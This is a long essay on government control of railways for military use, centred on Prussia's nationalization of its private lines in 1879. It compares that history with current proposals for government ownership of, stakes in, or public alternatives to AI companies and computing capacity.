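# State control of railways for military use and what it implies for defense claims on AI computing and AI companies

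## Railways, armies and the kinds of state control

Between the 1860s and 1920, governments in Europe and North America made growing military claims on railways whose ordinary business was carrying coal, grain, passengers and mail. They bought private railway companies, paid for lines their armies wanted, assigned staff officers to work with railway managers, took over private lines in wartime and moved troops ahead of civilian freight. These railways were dual-use infrastructure, meaning networks or facilities built mainly for civilian customers that armed forces also depend on. The computing capacity behind artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming dual-use infrastructure too. Governments now make or consider claims on commercial data centers and AI companies, and several of these resemble the earlier claims on railways.

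### Why armies came to depend on a network built for trade

Before railways, an army moved at the pace of a walking man. *The tempo of operations in the age of steam* reports that Prussian troops in the Seven Years' War (1756–63) averaged about 17 km on a day of marching, a French army under Napoleon about 14 km, and Union troops in the American Civil War about 16 km. Generals gained speed by marching on more days of the week and rarely by marching farther in a day. Napoleon's advance on Ulm, on the Danube, in 1805 was about as fast as armies moved. His army, which World History Encyclopedia puts at 210,000 men, covered 500 miles (about 800 km) in 40 days, according to the blog post *Les Corps d’Armee est Victorieux* (2020). That average of 20 km a day was hard to sustain for so long, and it let him surround an Austrian army, which surrendered on 20 October.

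In 1830 a British regiment travelled 34 miles on the new Liverpool and Manchester Railway in two hours, a journey that would have taken two days on foot. The example comes from *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest* (Pratt, 1915), a main English source on the subject. Edwin Pratt was a British author writing during the war with Germany, and his later chapters treat German railway building as preparation for conquest. He also leaned toward the view that railwaymen, not officers, should manage railways in war. His dates and quantities are useful, but his account of German motives should be read with caution.

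Many soldiers at first doubted the military value of railways. A Berlin pamphlet of 1836 argued that trains might carry supplies and guns but that troops would arrive sooner on foot. Some early experience supported this view. In the early winter of 1850 Austria sent 75,000 men and 8,000 horses about 150 miles by rail to the Silesian frontier. The move took 26 days, as long as marching would have taken. The Austrians had single track, too few staff and wagons, bad weather and no plan. A year later a division of 14,500 men, with nearly 2,000 horses and 48 guns, went 187 miles by rail from Cracow to Hradish in two days. Pratt estimated that the same journey would have taken fifteen days by road, though his own marching rule of twelve miles a day with one day's rest in seven gives closer to eighteen. In 1859, when France went to war with Austria in Italy, French railways took about 76,000 men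 from Paris to the Mediterranean or the Sardinian frontier in ten days, against an estimated sixty by road. The Paris-Lyons company kept its ordinary traffic running throughout.

In Prussia's 1864 war with Denmark, trains moved more than 15,000 men and 4,600 horses 175 miles, according to HistoryNet. Pratt says the move took six days and would have taken sixteen by road. The trains therefore covered about 29 miles a day, compared with 12 or 13 for Napoleon's army on its march to Ulm.

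The force moved at only a little more than double Napoleon's pace, although a single train could cover 175 miles within a day. A force of that size needed many trains, and each had to load, keep its distance from the one in front, unload, and send its empty wagons back for the next party. An army's speed by rail therefore depended less on engines than on sidings, platforms, spare wagons and timetables, all of which railway managers controlled.

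Pratt argued that armies could not go back to the road because they had grown far larger, because the commander who assembled his troops first could take the initiative, and because such large forces used up food and ammunition every day in amounts that only trains could bring from a distant base. Rivalry between states also made armies depend on railways. In 1842 a French deputy named Marschall warned the Chamber of Deputies that the lines converging on the Rhine would let France's neighbors concentrate their forces there in 24 hours. A state facing such a neighbor could hardly rely on moving its own army on foot. According to The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, the German armies used railways in 1870 to mass 462,000 men on the frontier against 270,000 French.

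Railways helped armies only as far as the last station. Beyond it, soldiers still had to march and supplies still had to reach them. The day after they defeated the Austrians in June 1859, French troops had only biscuits too mouldy to eat and could not pursue the retreating enemy.

Armies relied on commercial railways instead of building their own mostly because of cost. An army needed enormous carrying capacity for a few weeks and might then not need it again for years, and only trade could keep that many engines and wagons busy in between. A French deputy, Bérigny, argued as early as 1833 that railways would let France defend its frontiers while spending less on its military. Helmuth von Moltke, later chief of the Prussian General Staff (the officers who planned the army's wars), wrote in 1843 that a few million spent on completing the railways would do more for national defense than the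 same money spent on new fortresses. The drawback was that the capacity generals counted on largely belonged to others, who had their own customers to serve.

### Who owned the railways

Railway ownership could be complicated, as it was in Prussia. Until 1850 private companies controlled all Prussian railways. After that the state built some lines, bought others, and managed still others for their private owners. By 1877, 50 separate managements ran the kingdom's 17,948 km of line. Of these, 39 were private and ran 9,648 km, a little over half the network. Twelve of the private companies had less than 100 km each. Passengers and freight passed from one company's line to another's at 175 stations.

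These counts come from the case for state ownership that the Prussian cabinet put to parliament in 1879, which Railroad Gazette published in English the next year as *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership*. The ministers were asking for money to buy the private lines and had reason to make the network look chaotic, so their figures deserve more trust than their descriptions. Each company owned its own freight cars and wanted them back. On an average day in 1878, the Rhenish Railroad Company, one of the large private lines, had 2,798 of its 12,333 freight cars running on other companies' tracks. An officer who wanted to send a corps across the country had to deal with several boards of directors and with freight cars scattered across the network.

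### Six kinds of state control

Governments had several ways to get what they wanted from such companies, and most did not involve ownership. They are listed below in order of how much control passes from the owner to the state, from least to most.

1. Supervision: the state sets rules and inspects, and the company runs its business within them. Under Prussia's railway law of 1838, officials had to approve a company's building plans and could revoke its charter if it broke the terms.
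2. Subsidy with conditions: the state gives money, land or credit and asks for something in return. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, by the account in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), US railroad companies received public land and 30-year loans and carried government freight and passengers at special low rates.
3. Joint planning: officers and railway managers prepare the military use of a line together, while the company goes on running it. In 1870 commissions of military and civilian officials, known as line commissions, supervised the lines that carried German troops to the French frontier.
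4. Priority orders: the company must serve the state's order before those of its other customers. On 4 August 1914 Germany's generals put the railways on a military timetable, a schedule that the army had prepared in peacetime, and stopped all civilian passenger trains except those carrying reservists.
5. Possession: in an emergency the state temporarily runs or directs private property, while the owners keep title and receive payment. A US law of January 1862 let the president take over any railroad when he judged that public safety required it, and provided for commissioners to assess what the owners should get.
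6. Purchase: the state becomes the owner of a company's assets by paying its shareholders. Prussia did this with its main private railways from 1879.

The ranking is rough. Possession gives a government more say in the daily running of a railway than any kind of control above it on the list, but it ends with the emergency, while purchase lasts. A subsidy may give a government more control over a company that is short of cash than inspection gives it over a rich one. Governments also used several kinds of control at once. In the 1870s Germany supervised its private railways, planned with them and owned a growing share of the network. Article 47 of the imperial constitution also obliged every line to carry troops at uniform reduced rates and to obey the imperial authorities on the use of the railways. The article was written as a rule for supervised companies, but in a war it worked as a claim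 to priority use of the railways.

The kinds of state control differ in who pays as well as in who decides. Supervision costs the treasury little because the company pays to comply, and the Prussian ministers admitted that officials often could not enforce their rules without serious financial harm to the owners. They concluded that the state should buy the railways, though a critic could as easily have concluded that it should compensate the owners for complying. When the state buys a railway, taxpayers take on all the costs, along with the profits and losses.

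Under all six kinds of control, the state still needed people who knew how to run trains, because a stronger legal claim did not give it that skill. For example, the US War Department appointed Daniel McCallum to head the railroads it took over in 1862. He had been general superintendent of the Erie Railroad for years.

### Compute, data centers and AI developers

An AI model of the kind now widely used is a very large set of numbers that a computer applies to a user's input, such as a question or a picture. Developers arrive at those numbers through training, in which thousands of specialized chips process enormous amounts of data, often for weeks or months. Running the trained model for users requires additional chips. The industry calls this processing capacity compute. Most of it is in data centers, large buildings that supply the chips with electricity and cooling.

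Two kinds of company matter here, cloud providers and AI developers. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing capacity in their data centers to customers such as hospitals, banks and armies. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models and set the terms on which others may use them. Google does both. Many developers rent most of their hardware from cloud providers. McKinsey, cited by Brookings, estimates that worldwide spending on AI data centers will reach $5.2 trillion by 2030, about 40 percent of it in the United States.

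Cloud providers are more like the railway companies than AI developers are, since cloud providers and railways both sell the use of expensive equipment to all sorts of customers. Prussia's law of 1838 required a railway to carry every customer's goods on the same published terms. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own terms and can use them to rule out particular uses of its models, including military ones.

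AI infrastructure is often compared to railways, though much of the comparison concerns regulation or investment bubbles, not defense. The Brookings commentary followed a suggestion by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, that the government might guarantee the financing of AI computing. It compares chips, data centers and cloud platforms to the engines, depots and tracks of the nineteenth century. US railroads took public land and loans, then charged small towns with a single line as much as they could bear, until Congress created a regulator in 1887. The commentary concludes that public money for data centers should come with a duty to serve everyone on fair terms. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, uses the railroads to discuss local resistance to data centers, and takes from the historian Richard White's book *Railroaded* (2011) a warning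 about investment mania and building ahead of demand. The column mentions military use in passing, remarking that the railroads let US forces control territory the country had until then colonized only on paper.

Lessons drawn for those purposes need checking before anyone applies them to defense. According to Brookings, the conditions attached to the 1862 subsidies worked for one customer, the federal government, which got its low rates, while farmers in towns with one railroad had no such leverage. A state that wants transport for its army may be satisfied with an arrangement that a regulator would consider a failure.

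Brookings also counts computing capacity among the "non-rivalrous" assets, which one person can use without leaving less for another. Data and software fit that definition because anyone can copy them, but computing capacity does not, because a chip working on one customer's job cannot work on another's at the same moment. A military claim on a full data center therefore displaces another user, much as a troop train did on a busy line.

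## How and why Prussia bought its private railways

Prussia began buying its main private railways in 1879 and continued through the 1880s, in peacetime and with payment to the shareholders. Most of the evidence about the government's reasons points to freight rates, revenue and the wish of Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's leading minister and the first German chancellor, to strengthen the Empire he had founded in 1871. Many later writers have nonetheless treated the purchases as a military measure, and the army did gain from them.

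### A private network with a purchase clause

The early German governments left railways to private capital largely because they had no money and did not want to borrow. *The Development of the German Railroad System* (Heinze and Kill, 1988) traces this reluctance to the political obligations that came with loans. A Prussian law of 1820 required a national assembly's consent for new state debt, and the king did not want to call one.

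Prussia's railway law of 1838 let a company take the land it needed and gave it, for a limited period, the sole right to run trains on its track. In return, the company had to accept inspection, publish its tariffs, and lower its rates once it earned more than 10 percent on its capital. The state could also buy a line 30 years after it opened, for 25 times the average dividend of the previous five years, according to an October 1879 article in The Spectator, a London weekly.

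Suppose a share with a face value of 100 marks had paid an average dividend of 5 marks a year. The legal price was then 125 marks. If the state borrowed that sum at 4 percent, it owed 5 marks a year in interest, the same amount the shareholder used to receive. The treasury gained if it could borrow at a lower rate or run the line at a higher profit. Five poor years also lowered the price, because they lowered the average dividend.

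The state went into railways itself before the thirty years had passed. From 1850 it built lines that had attracted no investors. It had guaranteed interest to the shareholders of some weak companies, and sometimes taking over the line was cheaper than continuing to pay. It also stepped in when other companies ran out of money halfway through building. In 1866 Prussia annexed territories that had their own state railways, and after 1871 it spent part of the indemnity from defeated France on more lines. Germans called the resulting mix of state and private railways the mixed system. By the autumn of 1879, according to The Spectator, the state controlled about 11,000 km of Prussian railway and did not control about 5,000 km.

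By then the government regulated the companies, was their largest competitor, and managed some of them. The ministers admitted in 1879 that an official who ran both a private line for its owners and a state line competing for the same traffic could hardly serve both fairly.

### The Empire's failed attempt

Bismarck at first wanted the Empire to control the railways. The Empire was a federation. Prussia was by far its largest member, but Bavaria, Saxony, Württemberg and others kept their own governments and state railways. The imperial constitution treated all German lines as one connected network, but no imperial official was responsible for unifying them. The Reichstag, the national parliament, did not pass a proposal for a supervisory authority in May 1872. A second attempt in June 1873 created the Imperial Railway Office (Reichseisenbahnamt). Banzawa (2012), in *What caused the failure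 of nationalisation of the railway system in Germany?*, traces the office's history through its surviving files.

The Office started work that September with a budget of 59,100 marks. Bismarck meant it to enforce an Imperial Railway Law that did not yet exist. The first bill for it failed in May 1874, and the Office's president, Alfred Scheele, resigned the same month. His successor, Albert Maybach, saw a second bill fail in 1875. Both bills failed because the other German governments, which voted in the Federal Council, did not want Berlin supervising their railways. In 1876 Bismarck went further and proposed public ownership of the railways. He told the Prussian parliament that the Empire had 63 railway territories, each equipped like a medieval lordship with tolls, customs and even the right to wage feuds. The other kingdoms still refused. Maybach left the Office in February 1877, and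 in December Bismarck remarked that nationalization had failed.

Historians usually explain the failure by particularism, the determination of the member states to run their own affairs. Allan Mitchell, whom Banzawa quotes, wrote that in railways "particularism and not nationalism was triumphant before 1890". Banzawa accepts this and adds a second cause, the weakness of the Office itself. It had about twenty established posts and no branches outside Berlin, so it relied on written information from the administrations it was supposed to supervise. It took on the job of compiling national railway statistics in 1873 and published the first volume in 1882. Between 1872 and 1879 the Prussian ministry issued 21 regulations on statistics to Prussian railways, but it sent the Office only eight of them. Banzawa's account explains well why the Office achieved so little with the powers it had. It is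 less convincing about the larger defeat, since a bigger staff with branches everywhere would still have had no law to enforce.

By March 1879 Maybach headed the Prussian Ministry of Public Works and could try buying private railways, which could achieve much of what the imperial bills had not. Purchases inside Prussia needed only the approval of the Prussian parliament, so Bavaria had no say. The Spectator, citing a German writer, estimated that buying the remaining private lines would give Prussia control of half the railways in Germany and an irresistible influence over the rest.

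The cabinet submitted its purchase bill in November 1879, and both houses of parliament approved it in December. A law of February 1880 authorized further purchases, which accelerated from 1884. The Empire never acquired the Prussian lines. Germany's railways passed to the national government only in 1920, after the monarchy had fallen.

### The case the ministers made

The ministers sent the bill to parliament with a long argument that Railroad Gazette later translated. Most of the argument concerns waste. The 39 private managements ran an average of 247 km each, and none had a territory to itself. Nearly two-thirds of Prussian railways' freight revenue in 1877, 245 million of 373 million marks, came from goods that passed from one management to another. Clerks had to divide the receipts for each of these shipments among the railways involved, which often took months and sometimes a year.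 They worked with 184 general tariffs and 351 special rates for through traffic inside Germany alone. At the 175 stations where different managements met, each railway often kept its own freight sheds, shunting engines and wagon inspectors, and each railway's inspectors would check the same wagons.

The railways used their freight wagons inefficiently. In 1877 wagon axles on Prussian lines covered 3,681 million km, of which 1,343 million km, or 36 percent, were under empty wagons. The ministers admitted that some of this was unavoidable, since wagons carried coal out of the coalfields and had little to bring back. But they blamed much of it on divided ownership. A wagon that had carried goods onto another company's line could be reloaded only for a destination on its home line or on the way there. Stationmasters paid rent for every day another company's wagon stayed, so they sent it home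 quickly, full or empty. When wagons were scarce, each company hurried to call its own back, which made the shortage worse.

Competition had also produced lines that trade did not need. In the Ruhr coalfield, 56 mines and works had sidings to two railways and another 12 had sidings to three. Three lines joined Berlin to the industrial west, and on two of them the express trains left at the same minute. Where companies had stopped competing and agreed to share traffic, some freight travelled twice the shortest distance so that each company got its portion.

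The ministers said they could not calculate exactly how much a single management would save. They assured parliament that even the lowest estimate was large, but did not give it. The Spectator, however, reported that existing state lines needed twice as many workers as private lines for the same traffic and charged more for freight. Neither side's figures settle whether state management saved money, because the state lines included many that investors had refused to build.

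The picture of chaos also omits much voluntary cooperation. The railways had been members of an Association of German Railway Administrations since 1847, and Flood (2020), in *The Association of German Railway Administrations (Verein Deutscher Eisenbahn-Verwaltungen) 1847-1914*, credits it with a standardized network across dozens of states. Flood wants to restore a neglected body to its place in history and may overstate its achievements. Still, trains could already run from one company's track to another's without any change of owner. The companies had not managed to agree on a common pool of wagons or a simple set of rates, and the ministers' evidence is strongest on those two points.

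### Where the ministers mentioned defense

Early in the document, the ministers put national defense first among several reasons why the state was the natural owner of railways in Germany. They wrote that England and the United States could treat defense as secondary when choosing a railway system because of their location, but that in Germany it was "of grave importance". The other reasons included the influence of soldiers and officials in German society, the government's habit of looking after public welfare, and a supposed lack of enterprise among individual Germans.

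The ministers wrote in a later passage that for a country with Germany's frontiers, the interests of defense were of "preponderating importance" in shaping the railway system. They said the state needed direct military routes with enough capacity for any war, connections to every army district, and stations where troops and guns could board. It also had to be able to destroy important structures quickly and to organize the railway workforce in peacetime so that the lines would be usable at once in war.

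This strongly worded passage takes up about one page, and the discussion of freight, rates, customs policy and equal treatment of shippers that follows takes up about eleven. The passage belongs to a chapter on what the government had to look after regardless of who owned the tracks. When the ministers explain at the end why the state should own the railways, and why in 1879, they write about cheap and stable rates, the sensible use of the country's capital, the condition of the treasury and the mood of shareholders, and do not mention war again.

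Defense mattered to the argument for purchase partly because private companies might not build what the army wanted in peacetime. Article 47 of the constitution gave the imperial authorities a claim on every line in wartime, but it provided no money in peacetime. An army might want a second track, or a platform long enough for a troop train, on a line where ordinary traffic would never pay for either. The government believed it could order companies to build these, but the companies disagreed. The ministers conceded that whether defense required a particular track or station was often open to "very different opinions". Financially weak companies could not have paid for the work anyway. Several chartered during the boom around 1870 had been unable to finish even the lines in their approved plans.

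Once the state owned the railway, it could decide to build the second track and pay for it. This is the most plausible military reason for the purchase, and it has more to do with who would pay for capacity than with who would give orders in wartime. However, the state could have met the same need by subsidizing individual projects. Prussia had also already decided to build a line from Berlin to Wetzlar, almost entirely for military reasons, without planning to buy up the network.

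### What shareholders received

The ministers preferred to take over a railway without dissolving the company that owned it, because dissolution would have caused loss and delay. The state would take complete control of the line and pay the company a fixed annual rent, giving shareholders a regular income from the government instead of a dividend that rose and fell with trade. Dividends had swung wildly for a decade, so the ministers thought they could offer a shareholder his previous income "or even a little less" and still expect him to be grateful.

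They also hinted at what would happen to companies that declined, writing that the government had so far spared private lines the full force of competition from its own and could not do so for long. The Spectator wrote more bluntly that the state could crush any company that held out. By October 1879, three large companies, the Berlin–Stettin, the Magdeburg–Halberstadt and the Cologne–Minden, had accepted the state's terms. Shareholders of the Berlin–Potsdam–Magdeburg had voted three to one against theirs.

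The Magdeburg–Halberstadt railway shows how complicated such a sale could be. The socialist writer Friedrich Engels described it in *The Socialism of Mr. Bismarck*, an article for a French newspaper in early 1880 that drew on an 1877 exposé of company promoters. According to Engels, the company's directors had issued 16 million francs' worth of shares to build three branch lines, and the money disappeared before construction began. After the stock market crash of 1873, the company's shares were close to unsaleable. The Discount Society, a large Berlin bank, nevertheless sold 120 million francs' worth of shares in this railway and lines merged with it to funds that the Empire had set up with the French indemnity, the largest of which supported disabled veterans.

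Prussia's offer of a secure income to the company's shareholders therefore also rescued an investment of the imperial government. It moved the risk from the veterans' fund, and from the speculators who still held shares, to Prussian taxpayers. Engels wanted to discredit Bismarck and his bankers, so his account of their intentions needs caution. Whatever they intended, there was a conflict of interest, because the Empire stood to gain from any price that Prussia paid.

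Engels's best evidence that the state overpaid is the rise in share prices. Shares in two major lines, which he did not name, stood at 103 and 108 in December 1878. By early 1880, after the state had bought the lines, the shares had reached 148 and 158, increases of 44 and 46 percent. In *Engels to Eduard Bernstein*, a letter of November 1882, he offered this rise as proof that the state had "bought up the bourgeoisie".

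Lower risk to shareholders explains part of that rise. At the 4 percent implied by the law of 1838, a price of 148 corresponds to a guaranteed income of about 5.9 marks a year on a 100-mark share. An investor in 1878 who expected the same 5.9 marks from a private company, but doubted that it would keep paying, might well have offered only 103. The state's promise removed that doubt, so the share price rose even though the expected income had not changed. Taxpayers took on a real cost, because they would have to make up the rent in a bad year. Whether the state overpaid depends on what the lines later earned, which cannot be judged from share prices in 1880.

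### The dispute over motives

Engels is also the source of the best-known version of the military explanation. He charged that Bismarck had taken over the chief Prussian lines under no economic compulsion. Bismarck wanted, he said, to control them in case of war, to turn railway workers into voters for the government, and "especially" to gain an income that did not depend on parliament. The word "especially" shows that Engels put revenue ahead of war. In an 1880 article, written while the purchases were under way, he did not mention war. He argued that the idea came from two Berlin banks that were stuck with railway shares after the crash and wanted to sell them to the state.

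The banks did have an interest, and they had ties to the government. Bismarck's personal banker, Gerson Bleichröder, ran one of them, and Scheele, the first head of the Imperial Railway Office, had been an executive of the other. The dates fit Engels's theory less well, because the proposal for an imperial railway authority dates from May 1872, a year before the crash, when the banks were still buying. That proposal was for supervision, so the banks may still have been behind the later turn to purchase, but Bismarck was already interested in the railways before the crash.

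The Spectator offered a third explanation in the weeks before the bill. Its writer predicted that figures would count for little because Bismarck wanted to concentrate authority in Berlin and bind the member states together, as he had already done with the currency, the post and the courts. The order of events fits this explanation. Bismarck spent years trying to give the railways to the Empire and settled for Prussian ownership only when the other states had blocked him. If he had mainly wanted the income, it would have made little sense to first offer the railways to a treasury that Prussia shared with its rivals.

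There is no sign of a comparable push from the army in the years before the bill. Moltke's preference in 1843 for railways over fortresses was an argument for building lines, not for state ownership. In 1870 his armies reached the French frontier, supervised by the line commissions, over a network in which private companies still played a large part. After the war the Empire took direct ownership of the railways of Alsace-Lorraine, on the new border with France, so the lines closest to the most likely enemy were already state-owned.

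The files of the Imperial Railway Office give a similar impression. In the early 1880s a technical councillor named Wiebe handled the preparation of railways for war, along with timetables, accident reports, late trains and the design of light railways. When he died in 1883, his colleagues asked for a replacement, but Maybach, by then busy buying railways for Prussia, advised leaving the post empty for a while. It stayed empty until October 1884. The General Staff had its own railway officers, so the gap did not leave Germany unprepared, but a government that valued the railways chiefly for war would probably have filled the post sooner. Banzawa records in a table of events that Bismarck and Maybach turned down a military request connected with mobilization in 1889.

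Economic historians have mostly looked for the causes of the purchase in business and politics. In Banzawa's summary, Rainer Fremdling stressed the vitality of the private companies and thought state ownership unimportant to the growth of German railways, while Dieter Ziegler saw the purchase as the start of routine state intervention in the economy. Volker Then called the sale the railway entrepreneurs' last decision. That reading fits the shareholders who sold willingly at a good price, but not those of the Berlin–Potsdam–Magdeburg railway.

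If the problem was monopoly and high rates, the state could have required track owners to let anyone's trains use their lines for a fee, so that carriers competed on the same rails. Economists have argued that this would have solved the problem without the state buying the railways. The law of 1838 already provided for other carriers to use a company's line once its exclusive period ended, but by 1879 nobody had made this work. The ministers explained that several operators could safely share a line only over short distances.

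That objection had some force on a crowded main line with the signals of the time. But the ministers dismissed shared tracks in a few sentences, after spending many pages on the evils of private rates. Sharing would have brought the treasury no profits and given Berlin no new authority over the network, which may partly explain why they gave it so little attention. It would also have been worse for the army than the existing system, since officers would have had to deal with more operators on each line.

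### Rates, revenue and parliament after the purchase

The ministers had promised simple and cheap freight rates, but they also wrote that a state railway needed a suitable return on its capital, just as a private company did. How low rates could go therefore depended on how much money the treasury wanted from the railways, and in the decades before 1914 railway surpluses became one of the main supports of the Prussian budget. Fremdling, as Banzawa quotes him, found that state ownership "reproduced merely this inefficient traffic performance, only on another level". Prussia, Bavaria, Saxony and the other states still ran separate railways, although the boundaries between private companies had gone. He thought that ownership by the Empire, as Bismarck had first planned, could have prevented this.

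The purchase also shifted power from parliament to the government. In the 1830s, the king's ministers had left railways to private capital partly because borrowing would have meant calling an assembly. The ministers of 1879 borrowed with parliament's consent and gained a large annual income without a new tax. Deputies still voted on the budget, but railway income left the government with less need to ask them for money or bargain for it, as Engels had predicted.

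Even people who favored the purchase worried about this concentration of power. *Die Gefahren der Eisenbahn-Centralisation und ihre Verhütung* ("The Dangers of Railway Centralization and Their Prevention"), an article in the German political weekly *Die Grenzboten*, accepted state control as a stage that all the railways of continental Europe would inevitably reach. The article said the votes of December 1879 had opened the way to state control in Prussia, and it was already concerned with how to contain the consequences.

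The purchases simplified the army's planning, because officers had fewer separate managements to deal with in each district and the wagons increasingly belonged to one owner. Nothing suggests that they needed this to plan a mobilization, since they had planned one without it in 1870.

### Why other states bought railways

Prussia was one of many states that nationalized railways in these decades, and comparing countries can reveal patterns that one government's records don't show. *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems* (Bogart 2009) compared countries' railway networks between 1860 and 1912. It found that nationalization went further in countries whose neighbors had greater military capability. Nationalization also went further in countries with weak constraints on the executive and in those with French or German civil law.

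The finding about neighbors is the best general evidence for a military motive, and it makes the ministers' talk of exposed frontiers more credible. But it does not show what motivated any particular government. A country with strong neighbors may also have had a large state that was used to running things, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two. Prussia in 1879 had nearly all the features that Bogart associates with nationalization, including powerful neighbors, a government that parliament could not remove, and German law. Any of them could have been decisive.

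Bogart also found that nationalization slowed the growth of railway mileage. Generals who favored nationalization had reason to worry about this, because an army moving toward a frontier needs many parallel lines. A state could gain fuller control of its railways but end up with fewer lines than private companies would have built.

Japan bought seventeen private railway companies under a law of 1906, a year after its war with Russia. The army objected to private ownership because foreigners could buy shares in the companies. Officers worried that foreign investors would own part of the lines that carried their troops, and perhaps learn how those lines operated. Prussian ministers had raised no such concern in 1879. A government with only that concern could ban or limit foreign shareholding, which would cost much less than buying the companies and would leave them in private hands.

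Marxist historians in Japan long called the country's 1906 purchase of private railways "Bismarckian nationalisation", meaning that an authoritarian government had bought them mainly for military use and had no economic reason to do so. Banzawa traces the phrase to Engels and reports that Yamada, a later Japanese historian of German railways, rejected it because German industry had grown out of separate regions, not from a single national design. The Marxist historians also misread Engels, who had named money as the main motive.

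## State ownership of AI companies and computing capacity

When Prussia bought its railways, it gained their income, control of their daily operations and the power to decide what to build. Proposals for state ownership in AI would often give a government only part of this. Some people want the government to buy AI companies outright, while others want it to take some of their shares or build its own computing capacity. Under a fourth approach, soft nationalization, the companies stay privately owned and the government controls them through contracts, security clearances and rules.

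### Buying the companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They think this could happen because leading models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free Chinese and open-source models. The government would split each company in two. The research arm would work like the existing national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the computing operations would become a utility regulated like water or electricity. Researchers would move to civil service pay, and investors could not expect a generous payout.

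This plan is based on the public interest, with no defense argument. Its nearest railway precedent predates 1879. From the 1850s, Prussia took over unfinished lines whose owners had run out of money, in order to complete them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that the US government would bring the leading labs into a project like the Manhattan Project, to protect their work from spies and stay ahead of China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes four events that could push Washington toward nationalization: a model with dangerous skill in hacking or biology, a training run that officials learn about too late, armed forces that come to depend on a company's model, and a Chinese breakthrough. The article also quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other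 strategic measures" for superintelligence, and treats it as contingency planning. It judges a takeover unlikely without a crisis, because the government would face hard questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the Constitution.

A government that owned an AI company could settle disputes over military use by rewriting the company's terms. The Pentagon and Anthropic had such a dispute in early 2026, over uses that the company had ruled out. The Prussian army had no such reason to want the state to buy the railways, because Article 47 of the imperial constitution already required every railway to carry its troops.

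### Shares in the companies

A government that owns shares gets part of a company's profits and may also get a say in running it. The Trump administration has taken stakes in many industries, announcing $26.7 billion of investments in thirty deals between January 2025 and July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. The Commerce Department announced seventeen of the deals, including the purchase of about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and the Defense Department disclosed seven. According to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), the Intel shares were worth $42 billion by July 2026, more than the government had put into all thirty deals, and no consolidated public ledger of the holdings existed. The US Treasury has the gain on Intel, at least on paper, whereas the sellers kept the rise in the share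 price when Prussia bought its railways.

The rights that come with these stakes vary. SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company, said that the government's stake carries no votes and no board seat, according to *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors*. The government may therefore profit from the company without directing it. The government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, reports that the administration used this share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The share gives the government this influence with hardly any financial stake in the company.

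In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its stock, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

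Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would go much further by imposing a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. A 5 percent annual dividend on the $7 trillion fund would come to $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity but could not support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

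Neither plan is mainly about defense. The security argument for government stakes is strongest for raw materials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* argues that China can tighten supplies of critical minerals once rival producers have left the market, so the United States must build up its own supplies faster than markets would. A government stake in a mine can pay for mining that would not otherwise happen. OpenAI, by contrast, has had no trouble raising money, and giving its shares away would bring in nothing to spend on extra capacity.

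A stake would also give the government a financial interest in decisions it is supposed to make on safety grounds. Axios points out that the government would profit from models whose release it might need to limit. The proposal became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Prussian officials who managed both private railways and competing state lines had a similar conflict of interest.

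Critics also expect bailouts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the situation to 2008, when governments rescued banks they were too entangled with to let fail. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the same worry in a November 2025 letter to the White House, summarized in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). Senator Sanders's office replies that under his bill the companies would bear any losses, because the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The government would indeed have no purchase money to lose, but a fund that paid every American a dividend would give a large group of voters a reason to want the companies rescued.

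### Publicly owned computing capacity

Some people would rather the state built its own computers. In a September 2024 report on the national security case for public AI, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, argued that public research programs had a long record of breakthroughs and that publicly built AI would speed up innovation.

Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers of this kind often rest on ideas six months out of date, a long time in the industry. The Vanderbilt report warned that companies dependent on government contracts would lose their innovative edge. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a set of notes that shares the report's title, Lockwood answers that foreign competitors threaten that edge more, and asks why the industry would move any faster with the government involved.

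Several governments already own some computing capacity. According to Schneier and Sanders, Switzerland, Spain and Singapore operate public AI labs. These countries, along with Germany and Australia, also have national supercomputing centers where the public can run AI models. The United States has long had national, regional and state supercomputing centers. These facilities mainly serve research and general use, so they show that a state can run large computers but are little evidence of whether an army could rely on them.

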